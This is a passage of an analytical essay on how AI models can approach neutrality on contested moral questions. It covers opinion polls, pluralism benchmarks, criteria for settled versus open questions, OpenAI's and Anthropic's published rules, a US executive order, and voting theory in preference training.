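A poll is not a vote, and reporting one doesn't take away anyone's rights. A minority can also benefit from accurate figures, particularly if its members overestimate the hostility around them. The teenager might be glad to learn that 71% of Americans told PRRI in 2025 that transgender people deserve the same rights as others. These replies support giving her the figures if she wants to know how people will react, but not using them to answer a question about her worth. Models can make this kind of mistake with balanced arguments too. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but it gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time.

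The most practical objection is that someone who asks what to do still doesn't know after hearing the distribution. If the mother asked a friend whether to make up one bed or two and the friend recited poll results, she would probably think the friend was avoiding the question.

The best reply is that reporting the distribution respects her judgement. She knows her daughter, her husband and the layout of the house, and the model lacks this information. Learning how others see the matter lets her decide without having to accept the developer's morals. This is a strong reason not to press a verdict on her but a weak one for giving her only percentages, because people exercise judgement by weighing reasons, and percentages don't include any. An answer that respected her judgement would also explain why some parents insist on separate rooms and why others don't.

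Users can check a report of opinion, which gives it a clear advantage over a verdict. If the model names the pollster, the date and the wording, strict and relaxed parents can look up the same page and agree about whether the model quoted it correctly. No accepted source lets them do this for the claim that the couple ought to share. However, the page won't show which other polls the model left out. A developer could reduce that problem by publishing the model's rules for selecting figures.

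### Listing positions without shares

A model could avoid the bandwagon problem by describing the main positions without saying how popular they are, which is the basic form of Overton pluralism. This gives users reasons without drawing attention to a group's small size. But positions listed side by side can look equally common, and Fisher and colleagues warn that they can also look equally credible.

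Even when an answer leaves out the shares, they can still affect it, because somebody has to decide which positions to include. Stray and colleagues suggest selecting positions with a method called proportionally representative clustering. If an answer has room for k positions, the method guarantees a place to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With four positions, a group needs at least a quarter of the population to be guaranteed a place. A group of 5% would have that guarantee only if the answer covered 20 positions, and few people would read an answer that long.

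Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many positions models cover in practice. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions about politics, religion, family and similar subjects. Each participant took three questions, wrote a short opinion on each, and rated how well the answers of eight models represented that opinion, from 1 to 5. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to sort them into groups with similar views. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. The basic score is

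coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

The researchers found six viewpoints on whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% wanted some regulation but also affirmed the right to own guns. An answer that represented only these two groups would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants would raise the score to 0.66. The first score treats viewpoints equally and the second treats people equally, so choosing between them is a choice about neutrality.

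The models averaged 0.39 on the basic score and 0.48 on the weighted one. On the weighted score, all but one model did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question. The strict threshold may partly explain this, because members of a large group can disagree about whether an answer represents them.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with the slant ratings from Hall, Westwood and Grimmer's study. On the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared, models that covered more viewpoints tended to be perceived as less neutral (correlation −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish a general trade-off. A plausible explanation is that a vague, middling answer may seem neutral because it offends nobody, even though it leaves out most of what people believe.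 An answer that states several views clearly gives readers more to object to.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer viewpoints after a user reveals a belief. A mother who mentions that she disapproves of sharing might therefore hear less about why other parents allow it.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes judging neutrality by how people on each side react to an answer. Under his standard, maximum equal approval, an answer should get as much approval as possible, equally from both sides. In his 2025 proposal, approval meant that people thought the answer fairly included their perspective. The 2026 study mainly measured it by whether people agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

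Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer. The method first discards an answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the method chooses the one with the smallest approval gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

Stray and colleagues tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated, and collected eight answers to each. Five were ordinary answers from different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each. Participants stated their position on an issue and rated an answer without knowing where it came from. The table gives average approval for five types of answer, on a scale from 0 (everyone strongly disapproved) to 1 (everyone strongly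 approved).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Suppose these averages were the scores for a single question. Grok's ordinary answer has the same gap between the two sides' ratings as the balanced answer, but both sides like it less, so the method discards it. Among the remaining four, there is no answer that both sides like more than another, so the one with the smallest gap wins, which is the balanced answer. The study actually compared answers issue by issue, and the balanced answer won on 60% of the issues.

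The results suggest that opponents can accept the same answer. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, and moving from a one-sided to a balanced answer reduced approval by less than 10% on average. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion. Some people objected to balance itself, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

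Both sides might approve of an answer because it is flattering or vague, even if it isn't accurate. Stray and colleagues expect people to reject misleading arguments from their opponents, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. They also respond to the concern that treating unequal groups equally preserves inequality. They argue that minorities often have less power, and that equal approval gives a small side as much influence over the answer as a large one. This helps a minority that counts as one of the sides, but not a group that the researchers leave out.

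None of the eight types of answer was designed to report opinion shares, so the study doesn't show how people would rate a report of the distribution. Researchers could add that type of answer and test it with the same method. The majority might well approve of it more than the minority would, in which case an accurate report would fail this test of neutrality.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

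Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear, fair and respectful of the user's control. The table applies each technique to the spare room and lists the qualities they think it lacks.

| Technique | What it would mean for the spare room | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
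| Avoidance | The model gives related information but no answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents the reasonable positions | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers strict and relaxed parents alike | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | The model adopts each parent's outlook | Safety, fairness |
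| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's general leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Families choose among models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

These are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and some are debatable. Uniform neutrality lacks only one quality in the table, but Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy it by giving everyone the same one-sided answer. The techniques also conflict. A model can't give all parents the same answer and also adopt each parent's outlook, so a developer has to decide which kind of neutrality matters more for a particular use.

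Reporting shares is not one of the eight techniques, and which one it most resembles depends on the question. If the mother asks what other parents think, the shares are a direct answer. If she asks what she should do, a bare percentage is closest to avoidance, because it gives her related information without answering her question. Adding the main reasons on each side would turn the reply into reasonable pluralism that also tells her how common each position is, but the reply would be longer, and she may only want a practical answer about how many beds to make.

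## Who decides which questions count as contested?

Presenting several positions makes sense only when more than one is reasonable. No developer wants a model to answer "Should slavery be legal?" with a case for each side. An even-handed policy therefore has to separate open questions, which get a balanced answer, from settled ones, which get a direct answer. Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question is open, because a developer may think, perhaps correctly, that one side has no good reasons for its view.

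People also disagree about which questions are contested. Those who think a question is settled will see a balanced answer as making a bad view look respectable, while those who think it is open will see an answer that takes a side as propaganda. Democrats and Republicans disagree so much about changing one's gender that they are unlikely to agree even on whether a model should treat the question as open.

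### A question that became settled

Gallup found that approval of marriage between black and white Americans rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. The question became settled, but these two figures don't show when. In 1948, when most American states banned interracial marriage, the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives adults the right to marry regardless of race. In January 1959 a Virginia judge sentenced Richard and Mildred Loving to a year in prison for marrying, but suspended the sentence on the condition that they leave the state.

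In June 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in Loving v. Virginia and struck down the bans on interracial marriage that 16 states still had. A year later, 73% of Americans still disapproved of interracial marriage. Approval first overtook disapproval in 1991, by 48% to 42%. Alabama's constitution contained an unenforceable ban until November 2000, when voters removed it, though about 40% voted to keep it.

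The date when interracial marriage became a settled question depends on the criterion. A developer relying on human rights declarations would have chosen 1948, one relying on American constitutional law would have chosen 1967, and one waiting for a large majority to approve might have waited until this century. A model in 1975 that took no stance on moral questions would have presented a respectful case against the Lovings' marriage. Most Americans at the time would have agreed with that case, though it would appall most people today.

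In *Controversy in the Classroom* (2009), Diana Hess, who studies how schools teach politics, calls questions "tipping" when they are moving from open to settled or from settled to open. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, after a group of prominent scientists called for a proper investigation of a possible laboratory accident. That was a factual question, but a company that classifies norms could just as easily treat a contested norm as settled too early.

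### Five ways to draw the line

The simplest criterion is whether people disagree. A developer can apply it with a poll and doesn't have to judge anyone's reasons, but it still has to choose a threshold. If a minority of 37% is enough to make a question contested, a model should be neutral about whether God created humans within the last 10,000 years. The philosopher Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that on this criterion even the shape of the Earth would become controversial if enough people denied the usual view.

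Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, builds on Dearden's work to defend a stricter criterion for teachers in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). A question is open when people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. If the arguments clearly favour one answer, teachers should teach it as correct, however many people reject it. Hand thinks education should help pupils form beliefs for good reasons, and a teacher who presents a well-supported answer as one option among several fails to do this. In a 2007 article, he examined the usual arguments against gay sex and concluded that they fail and that schools should therefore not teach its morality as an open question.

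Unlike a poll, Hand's criterion would have given the right result on interracial marriage in 1958. But somebody has to judge which views are reasonable, and people tend to find their own side's arguments stronger. Trevor Cooling, who writes about religion in schools, has argued against Hand that serious disagreement between communities that value reason should be enough to make a question open. This objection is stronger for a developer than for a teacher, because a developer's misjudgement may reach hundreds of millions of people before anybody notices a pattern. A teacher's misjudgement affects one classroom, and parents and colleagues can challenge it.

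Hand also considers, and rejects, a political criterion. Under this criterion, a question is open when it isn't settled by the public values that liberal democracies ask all their citizens to accept, such as equal citizenship and freedom of conscience. This would let a developer condemn slavery without adopting a complete moral theory, but it would leave much of private life open. For example, equal citizenship may rule out a law against unmarried couples sharing a bedroom, but it doesn't settle whether parents should let an unmarried couple share one in their home.

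Public values need interpretation, however, and interpretations change. In 1883 the Supreme Court upheld an Alabama law that punished interracial couples more harshly than other unmarried couples. It ruled that the law satisfied the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because the black and white partners faced the same penalty. In 1967 the Court applied the same guarantee and rejected this reasoning.

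Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, editors should cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, not its popularity with the public or other editors. They generally leave out views that only a tiny minority holds. Editors can use this rule to rank the views on a question, but not to declare a moral question settled. In an example from Wikipedia's own policy, an editor shouldn't write that genocide is evil, but may report who has described it that way. This is sensible in an encyclopedia, but a chatbot that answered "Is genocide justified?" with a list of people who have condemned it would seem evasive at best.

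In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American reporting on Vietnam, Daniel Hallin described how journalists informally sort questions and views into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, they take a value for granted and see no need to quote an opponent. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and debates in Congress, they aim for balance. In the sphere of deviance, they ignore or condemn the views. Hallin found that criticism of the war became respectable in the news largely as politicians and officials divided over it. His description is persuasive, but it would be a poor rule for deciding which questions are contested, because a political party could open a settled question just by disputing it.

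### The same two questions under each criterion

Two questions on which Americans divide in similar proportions show how far the criteria differ. In 2024, 71% told Gallup the law should allow doctors to end a patient's life painlessly if the patient and family request it. In 2026, 65% said the law should recognise same-sex marriages.

| Criterion | Should euthanasia be legal? | Should the law recognise same-sex marriage? |
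|---|---|---|
| People disagree | Open | Open |
| Contrary views are both reasonable | Probably open | Settled, if Hand's argument about gay sex extends to marriage |
| Public values don't settle it | Open, because personal freedom and the protection of life conflict | Settled, if equal citizenship includes access to marriage |
| Due weight | No verdict, with views covered as reliable sources cover them | No verdict, with views covered as reliable sources cover them |
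| Journalists' spheres | Legitimate controversy | Consensus in much of the press, controversy in conservative and religious outlets |

A poll can't separate same-sex marriage from euthanasia, and neither can due weight, though for a different reason. Under any of the other three criteria, same-sex marriage could count as settled and euthanasia as open, but each criterion relies on a step that opponents of same-sex marriage reject. Hand's argument was about sex, so an opponent could accept it and still hold that marriage is an institution for raising children with their biological parents. The two sides would then argue over whether that view is reasonable. On public values, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Constitution requires states to recognise same-sex marriages, but four of the nine justices dissented.

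The question may also be becoming contested again. In June 2025 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, called for the 2015 same-sex marriage decision to be overturned, and Republican support for same-sex marriage has fallen sharply. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the decision. A developer who treated the question as settled in 2022, when national support was at its peak, would find that harder to defend with polls now, though the question's status under Hand's criterion hasn't changed.

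### How OpenAI sorts questions

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a document on how its models should behave, combines several of these criteria. The section "Seek the truth together" covers factual questions, on which the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

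There are two exceptions. The model should clearly say that "fundamental human rights violations" such as slavery and genocide are wrong, which is close to the political criterion. It should also answer plainly where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, which is close to Hand's criterion. When it describes several views, it should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as they do on human origins, and on a moral question it is unclear whose acceptance counts.

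The exceptions work well for slavery but less well for questions near the line between settled and contested, such as the death penalty. Most Americans support it, while Amnesty International regards every execution as a human rights violation. OpenAI's examples of questions without moral ambiguity are whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war. Neither would help a model to classify same-sex marriage. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) about the examples that OpenAI added a year later. He argues that in many of them too many considerations support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

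OpenAI's blog post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that a reader should be able to take a realistic request and write a response that another reader recognises as clearly within or outside the rules, apart from judgement calls at the margins. The Model Spec falls short of this standard on same-sex marriage, because one careful reader could apply the human rights exception and write a plain yes, while another could follow the euthanasia example and give both sides.

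In some of its examples, OpenAI settles a moral question without acknowledging that it is one. In one, the model should tell a user who asks that it is "perfectly okay" to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with his wife. Gallup's polls have generally found that most Americans think pornography is morally wrong, although a married couple reading together is a milder case. In another example, the model should cheerfully say yes when a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and OpenAI marks a reply that dwells on the country's failings as a violation.

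These examples suggest that a question's wording affects how it is classified. Models tend to give a balanced answer when asked what the law should be, and to reassure users who ask about their own harmless choices. A tactful person would often do the same. But if the strict mother asks whether it is okay to give the couple separate rooms, and her daughter asks whether it is okay to share one, a model that follows this pattern may reassure both equally, and each could then quote its answer against the other.

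OpenAI also rules out avoiding a subject altogether. The October 2025 version describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda in itself, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. OpenAI accepts that its approach may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. It justifies this by saying that an assistant should help humanity without shaping it. When an earlier revision encouraged ChatGPT to discuss more controversial topics, TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* objected that OpenAI was naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" could be separated from controversy. The examples above support that objection, because deciding which context matters requires a view of which disputes are still open.

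### What OpenAI means by not "adjudicating morality"

In the March 2026 post, OpenAI argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. It instead describes a chain of command, in which the model follows OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business that built the product, then the user's. This argument is about whom the model obeys, and it doesn't show that OpenAI avoids moral judgements when it decides that euthanasia is an open question and slavery is not.

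In the same post, OpenAI accepts that some such judgements are unavoidable. It writes that models often work in situations where no moral answer has universal agreement, and that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make. It gives this as a reason to publish explicit rules, which people can read and dispute, rather than leave the decisions to the model. That is a good argument for openness, and it also applies to deciding which questions count as contested. Outsiders can currently dispute the few examples OpenAI has published, but they can't see how it would classify most other questions.

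OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that others can change. In one of its examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. OpenAI considers a plain no the correct reply, though it notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI has promised not to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover people who use another company's product built on the same model.

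### The October 2026 version

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec twice in 2026, in August and on 29 October. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, compares the two versions. "Seek the truth together" was still a main heading in August, but the October version uses five values as its headings, including honesty and transparency, and care.

The updated Model Spec keeps objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model may argue from one viewpoint if a user or developer explicitly asks, but it shouldn't guess which viewpoint would please them and adopt it. Conservative wording in a question about abortion is therefore not supposed to lead the model to give a conservative answer. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and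 practice.

日本時事新聞 reports a new principle that the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting, because its work affects people other than the user. This is sensible when the setting has a known norm, such as confidentiality in a doctor's office. But the family with the spare room has two norms, and the mother may mention neither in her request. The report also describes an instruction to mention important trade-offs briefly when several approaches would fit the norms and the user would probably want to compare them. That could help if the model recognized that the family might disagree.

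OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the spec was revised because models need to exercise judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The more a model relies on its own judgement, the more its training text and judges, rather than a document the public can read, influence which questions it treats as contested.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions, use neutral rather than loaded terms, and avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should make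 the best case for most viewpoints on request and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

Consensus could mean agreement among the public, experts or reasonable people, and whether same-sex marriage counts as contested depends on which group is meant. The question is open among the public but may well be closed among moral philosophers, few of whom defend restricting marriage to opposite-sex couples. A model left to decide which questions are contested will probably rely on patterns of agreement in its training text, where graduates are overrepresented.

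Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn off its default balance on contested questions. Anthropic gives the example of a debate-practice service whose users know that the persuasive material it provides is one-sided. The option is useful there, but it means that users of some Claude-based products may not get balanced answers. OpenAI allows much the same thing.

### Neutrality in federal contracts

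On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

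The neutrality principle also gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma that models should not favour, and the order's introduction includes "transgenderism" and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with DEI. In Hallin's terms, the order moves these ideas towards the sphere of deviance, although tens of millions of Americans accept them. The order gives no example of a conservative dogma. An administration of the other party could keep both principles and replace DEI with an example that its own supporters dislike.

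Some of the order's complaints would persuade people who reject its politics. It cites one model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and America's founders, when generating pictures of them, and another that said a user shouldn't misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI uses nearly the same case as the second as an example of a question with an obvious answer. Both cases are easy to judge under almost any criterion. The order contains no test for harder ones, such as whether support for same-sex marriage, which most Democrats and a minority of Republicans share, is a partisan judgement.

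Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, defended the order as a light touch because it doesn't require or forbid any particular output, and a company can comply by disclosing how it has steered its model. Disclosure would help the user in OpenAI's affirmative action example. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, regarded the order as an unconstitutional attempt to control models' output and urged technology companies to resist it. The order's text supports Chilson's reading more than its title does. But a company that wants government business may avoid anything officials could call woke, even if the text permits it. Since most companies sell similar models to everyone, other users could be affected too.

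The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued guidance in December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models and get basic documentation from vendors, including a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. That month, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard AI contract clause that included the neutrality requirement. The guidance makes the order easier to enforce through paperwork, but like the order, it gives no test for what counts as ideological.

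### Who revises the rules, and how would a model know?

The three rules differ in who can change them.

| Rule | How it separates open from settled questions | Who revises it | Who contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Evidence, human rights, and whether a valid opposing view exists | OpenAI | Staff and members of the public who send feedback |
| Anthropic's constitution | Empirical or moral consensus, as the model judges it | Anthropic | Staff, outside experts and earlier Claude models |
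| Federal order | No general test, but it names DEI as a dogma | The president, with guidance from the budget office | Other federal agencies |

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says it usually revises the document in response to public feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in its safety policies, and new products or abilities. It doesn't list shifts in public opinion, though these could reach it as feedback. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the October 2026 revision, the company asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. The people who respond are unlikely to be representative of the population.

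OpenAI has consulted a broader group at least once. In 2025 it asked about a thousand people in different countries to rank model responses, then compared their rankings with those of a model instructed to apply the Model Spec. OpenAI found that the two largely agreed. It acknowledged that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which could have influenced how it read the Spec. It also acknowledged that a sentence in the Spec about serving the whole opinion spectrum can be read in ways that lead to different rankings. Participants who agree with OpenAI about which response is better might still disagree with it about which questions are contested.

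The rules have changed quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, includes the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* listed "Seek the truth together" as a main principle. By October 2025, if a user wrote that taxes are bad and asked the model to change their mind, the model was supposed to make a real attempt. 日本時事新聞 counts eight versions up to October 2026. OpenAI keeps the old versions online with a list of changes, so anyone can find out when a rule changed.

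Nothing similar records when a question changes category. OpenAI could reclassify euthanasia by replacing one example, but few questions have their own example. For the rest, the model has to apply general wording using what it learned in training, which may be out of date. The tests against the World Values Survey found that models often missed reversals in opinion. A model that judged consensus from its training text could therefore keep treating a question as settled after a large group had begun to dispute it, or as contested after nearly everyone had come to agree.

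A model with a search engine can find a new poll or court ruling, but it would still need a rule for what follows from it. If support for same-sex marriage fell to 55%, or the Supreme Court reversed its 2015 decision, a model using the people-disagree criterion or the political criterion would need to apply it again, while Hand would see no reason to change anything unless new arguments had appeared. A model may also not yet have learned a new rule it is meant to follow. OpenAI writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour and says that training may lag behind it.

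Developers could publish a dated list of borderline questions, stating how they classified each one and why. Wikipedia editors do something similar when they argue over due weight on public discussion pages, which record every comment and its date. A list would expose mistakes and let users see whether a classification rested on polls, rights or arguments. It would also give campaign groups a target for lobbying, which may be one reason companies prefer to publish general principles and a few easy examples.

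## What can a model do when it has to act on one answer?

The head of a private secondary school asks an AI agent to write to parents about next term's sex education lessons and to prepare the attendance list. She hasn't said whether parents have a choice. A balanced account of how parents disagree wouldn't help, because each pupil's name is either on the list or not. The agent has to make the lessons compulsory, let parents withdraw a child (opt-out), or include only children whose parents sign up (opt-in). A model that removes a comment from a forum or begins a letter "Dear Mr and Mrs" also applies a norm by default.

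Suppose the school has 100 parents, and each would rate the three options from −10 to +10, with negative ratings for options they find unacceptable. Their first choices split 55/30/15. The largest group has mild preferences, and the smallest has very strong ones.

| Parents | Compulsory | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 30 | −3 | +2 | +1 |
| 15 | −10 | 0 | +10 |

Reasonable rules for choosing give different results.

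| Rule | Compulsory | Opt-out | Opt-in | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule (first choices) | 55 | 30 | 15 | Compulsory |
| Sampling in proportion to support | 55% chance | 30% chance | 15% chance | Any of the three |
| Fewest people who find it unacceptable | 45 | 0 | 55 | Opt-out |
| Strength of feeling (total rating) | −130 | +115 | +125 | Opt-in |

### What each rule does to the parents

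Majority rule gives every parent an equal vote and is easy to explain. But here it imposes an option that 45 parents find unacceptable so that the other 55 can have something they slightly prefer. It would also have given no answer if the first choices had split 45/35/20, because no option would have had a majority.

An agent that sampled in proportion to support would make the lessons compulsory at about 55 of every 100 such schools. Each group would get its way somewhere. Parents would have no reason to lie about their first choice, because a parent's answer matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that people likewise have no reason to lie to AI systems that sample this way, provided that their satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features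 of the outcome. But two schools with identical parents could end up with opposite policies, and neither head could give a reason except luck. Sampling also gives a view held by 1% of people a 1% chance of being acted on, however cruel it is.

Choosing the option that the fewest people find unacceptable leads to opt-out lessons, which every parent can accept. That seems right for this school, but a compromise can also be unjust. Many gay couples regarded civil unions, the middle option in the 2004 exit poll, as second-class, yet a model that always minimised objections might have kept drafting civil-union forms. The rule also encourages parents to call every option except their favourite unacceptable. And some tasks, such as deciding whether to remove a comment, have no middle option.

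Weighing by strength of feeling protects people with a lot at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a university admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. A majority vote would remove information that a few students badly need. But weighing by strength of feeling can also let the people with the most extreme views decide, and it is easy to manipulate. Opt-in lessons win at the school by only 10 points. If one parent from the largest group claimed to rate opt-in at −10 and opt-out at +10, opt-out would lead by 124 to 116. Using the median rating instead of the average makes such exaggeration less effective, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes. But the median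 ratings here are +2, +1 and −1, so the median restores the majority's choice and ignores the strong feelings the rule was meant to count.

The agent could also leave the choice to someone else. The law would settle the matter in many state schools, though laws vary. Sweden has required sex education since 1955, California lets parents withdraw a child, and Arizona requires a parent's written permission. But the law may leave a private school free to choose, and it doesn't cover most norms, such as how to address a letter. The operator, perhaps a company selling software to schools, could set one policy for all its customers, but it knows nothing about these parents.

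The head is in a better position to decide, because she knows the school and the parents can complain to her or to the governors. The agent should ask her before it sends anything, since asking takes one message and nobody can recall a letter once 100 parents have read it. Deferring to her isn't neutral between the parents, since she may agree with one group. But an agent that asked about every norm it applied, even "Mr and Mrs", would hardly be worth using, so a developer still needs a rule for the cases where the agent doesn't ask.

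### Why no rule has every good property

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, when there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet four modest-sounding conditions without making one person a dictator:

- it works whatever rankings people hold;
- it produces a complete and consistent ranking for the group;
- if everybody prefers X to Y, the group's ranking puts X above Y;
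- the group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.

Most of the difficulty comes from the last condition, which the Borda count breaks. This method gives an option two points for each parent who ranks it first of three and one point for each who ranks it second. At the school, opt-out wins with 130 points, against 110 for compulsory lessons and 60 for opt-in. If the head then rules out opt-in, compulsory lessons beat opt-out by 55 to 45, although no parent has changed how they rank the two.

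Deciding each pair of options by majority vote avoids this problem but can produce a circle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Three well-known voting rules each put a different option first.

Arrow's theorem allows some rules to be better than others. With only two options, majority rule meets all four conditions. The theorem also concerns fixed rankings, so it doesn't cover methods that use ratings or random draws, though those methods have the problems already described. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in practice, designers usually have to relax the last condition.

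*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two theorems to preference training, Arrow's and one by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen showed that if a rule always respects unanimous preferences, it can guarantee at most one person control over their own affairs. This is a reason to keep some matters out of the collective decision. Opt-out and opt-in lessons both do this by letting each family decide for its own child.

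### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers who use preference training already rely on a voting rule, even if they never chose one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when judges differ in ways the preference data don't record, such as whether they are religious, young or parents, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. Each answer's score then reflects only how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative.

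If the 100 parents were the judges, opt-out lessons would win 45% of comparisons with compulsory lessons and 85% of comparisons with opt-in lessons, an average of 65%. Compulsory lessons would average 55% and opt-in lessons 30%. The reward model would rank opt-out lessons first, although a majority of the parents prefers compulsory lessons.

The earlier 60/40 calculation had only two answers, so training amplified the majority's view. With three answers, training can amplify a compromise. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the parents' choices puts opt-out about 0.28 points above compulsory. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the finished model would choose opt-out about 94% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. That may be welcome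 in a school policy, but they also note the classic complaint that the Borda count rewards blandness.

The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In practice, small technical decisions can change the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the judges' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by their number of head-to-head victories, so compulsory lessons win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that training also follows majorities when a single judge labels each comparison.

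Near-duplicate answers can also change which answer comes first. Suppose the candidates include six rewordings of the opt-out letter, and judges split evenly between any two of them. Each rewording would then win only about 54% of its comparisons, and compulsory lessons, still at 55%, would come first. A developer who included the rewordings could therefore reverse the school's policy without knowing that they affected it.

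Real reward models can't score every answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple type of reward model can rank one answer above another even when every judge prefers the second, because it has to fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes giving each answer its own correction, kept as small as possible, to restore guarantees such as ranking an answer higher when every judge prefers it.

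### Choosing the rule on purpose

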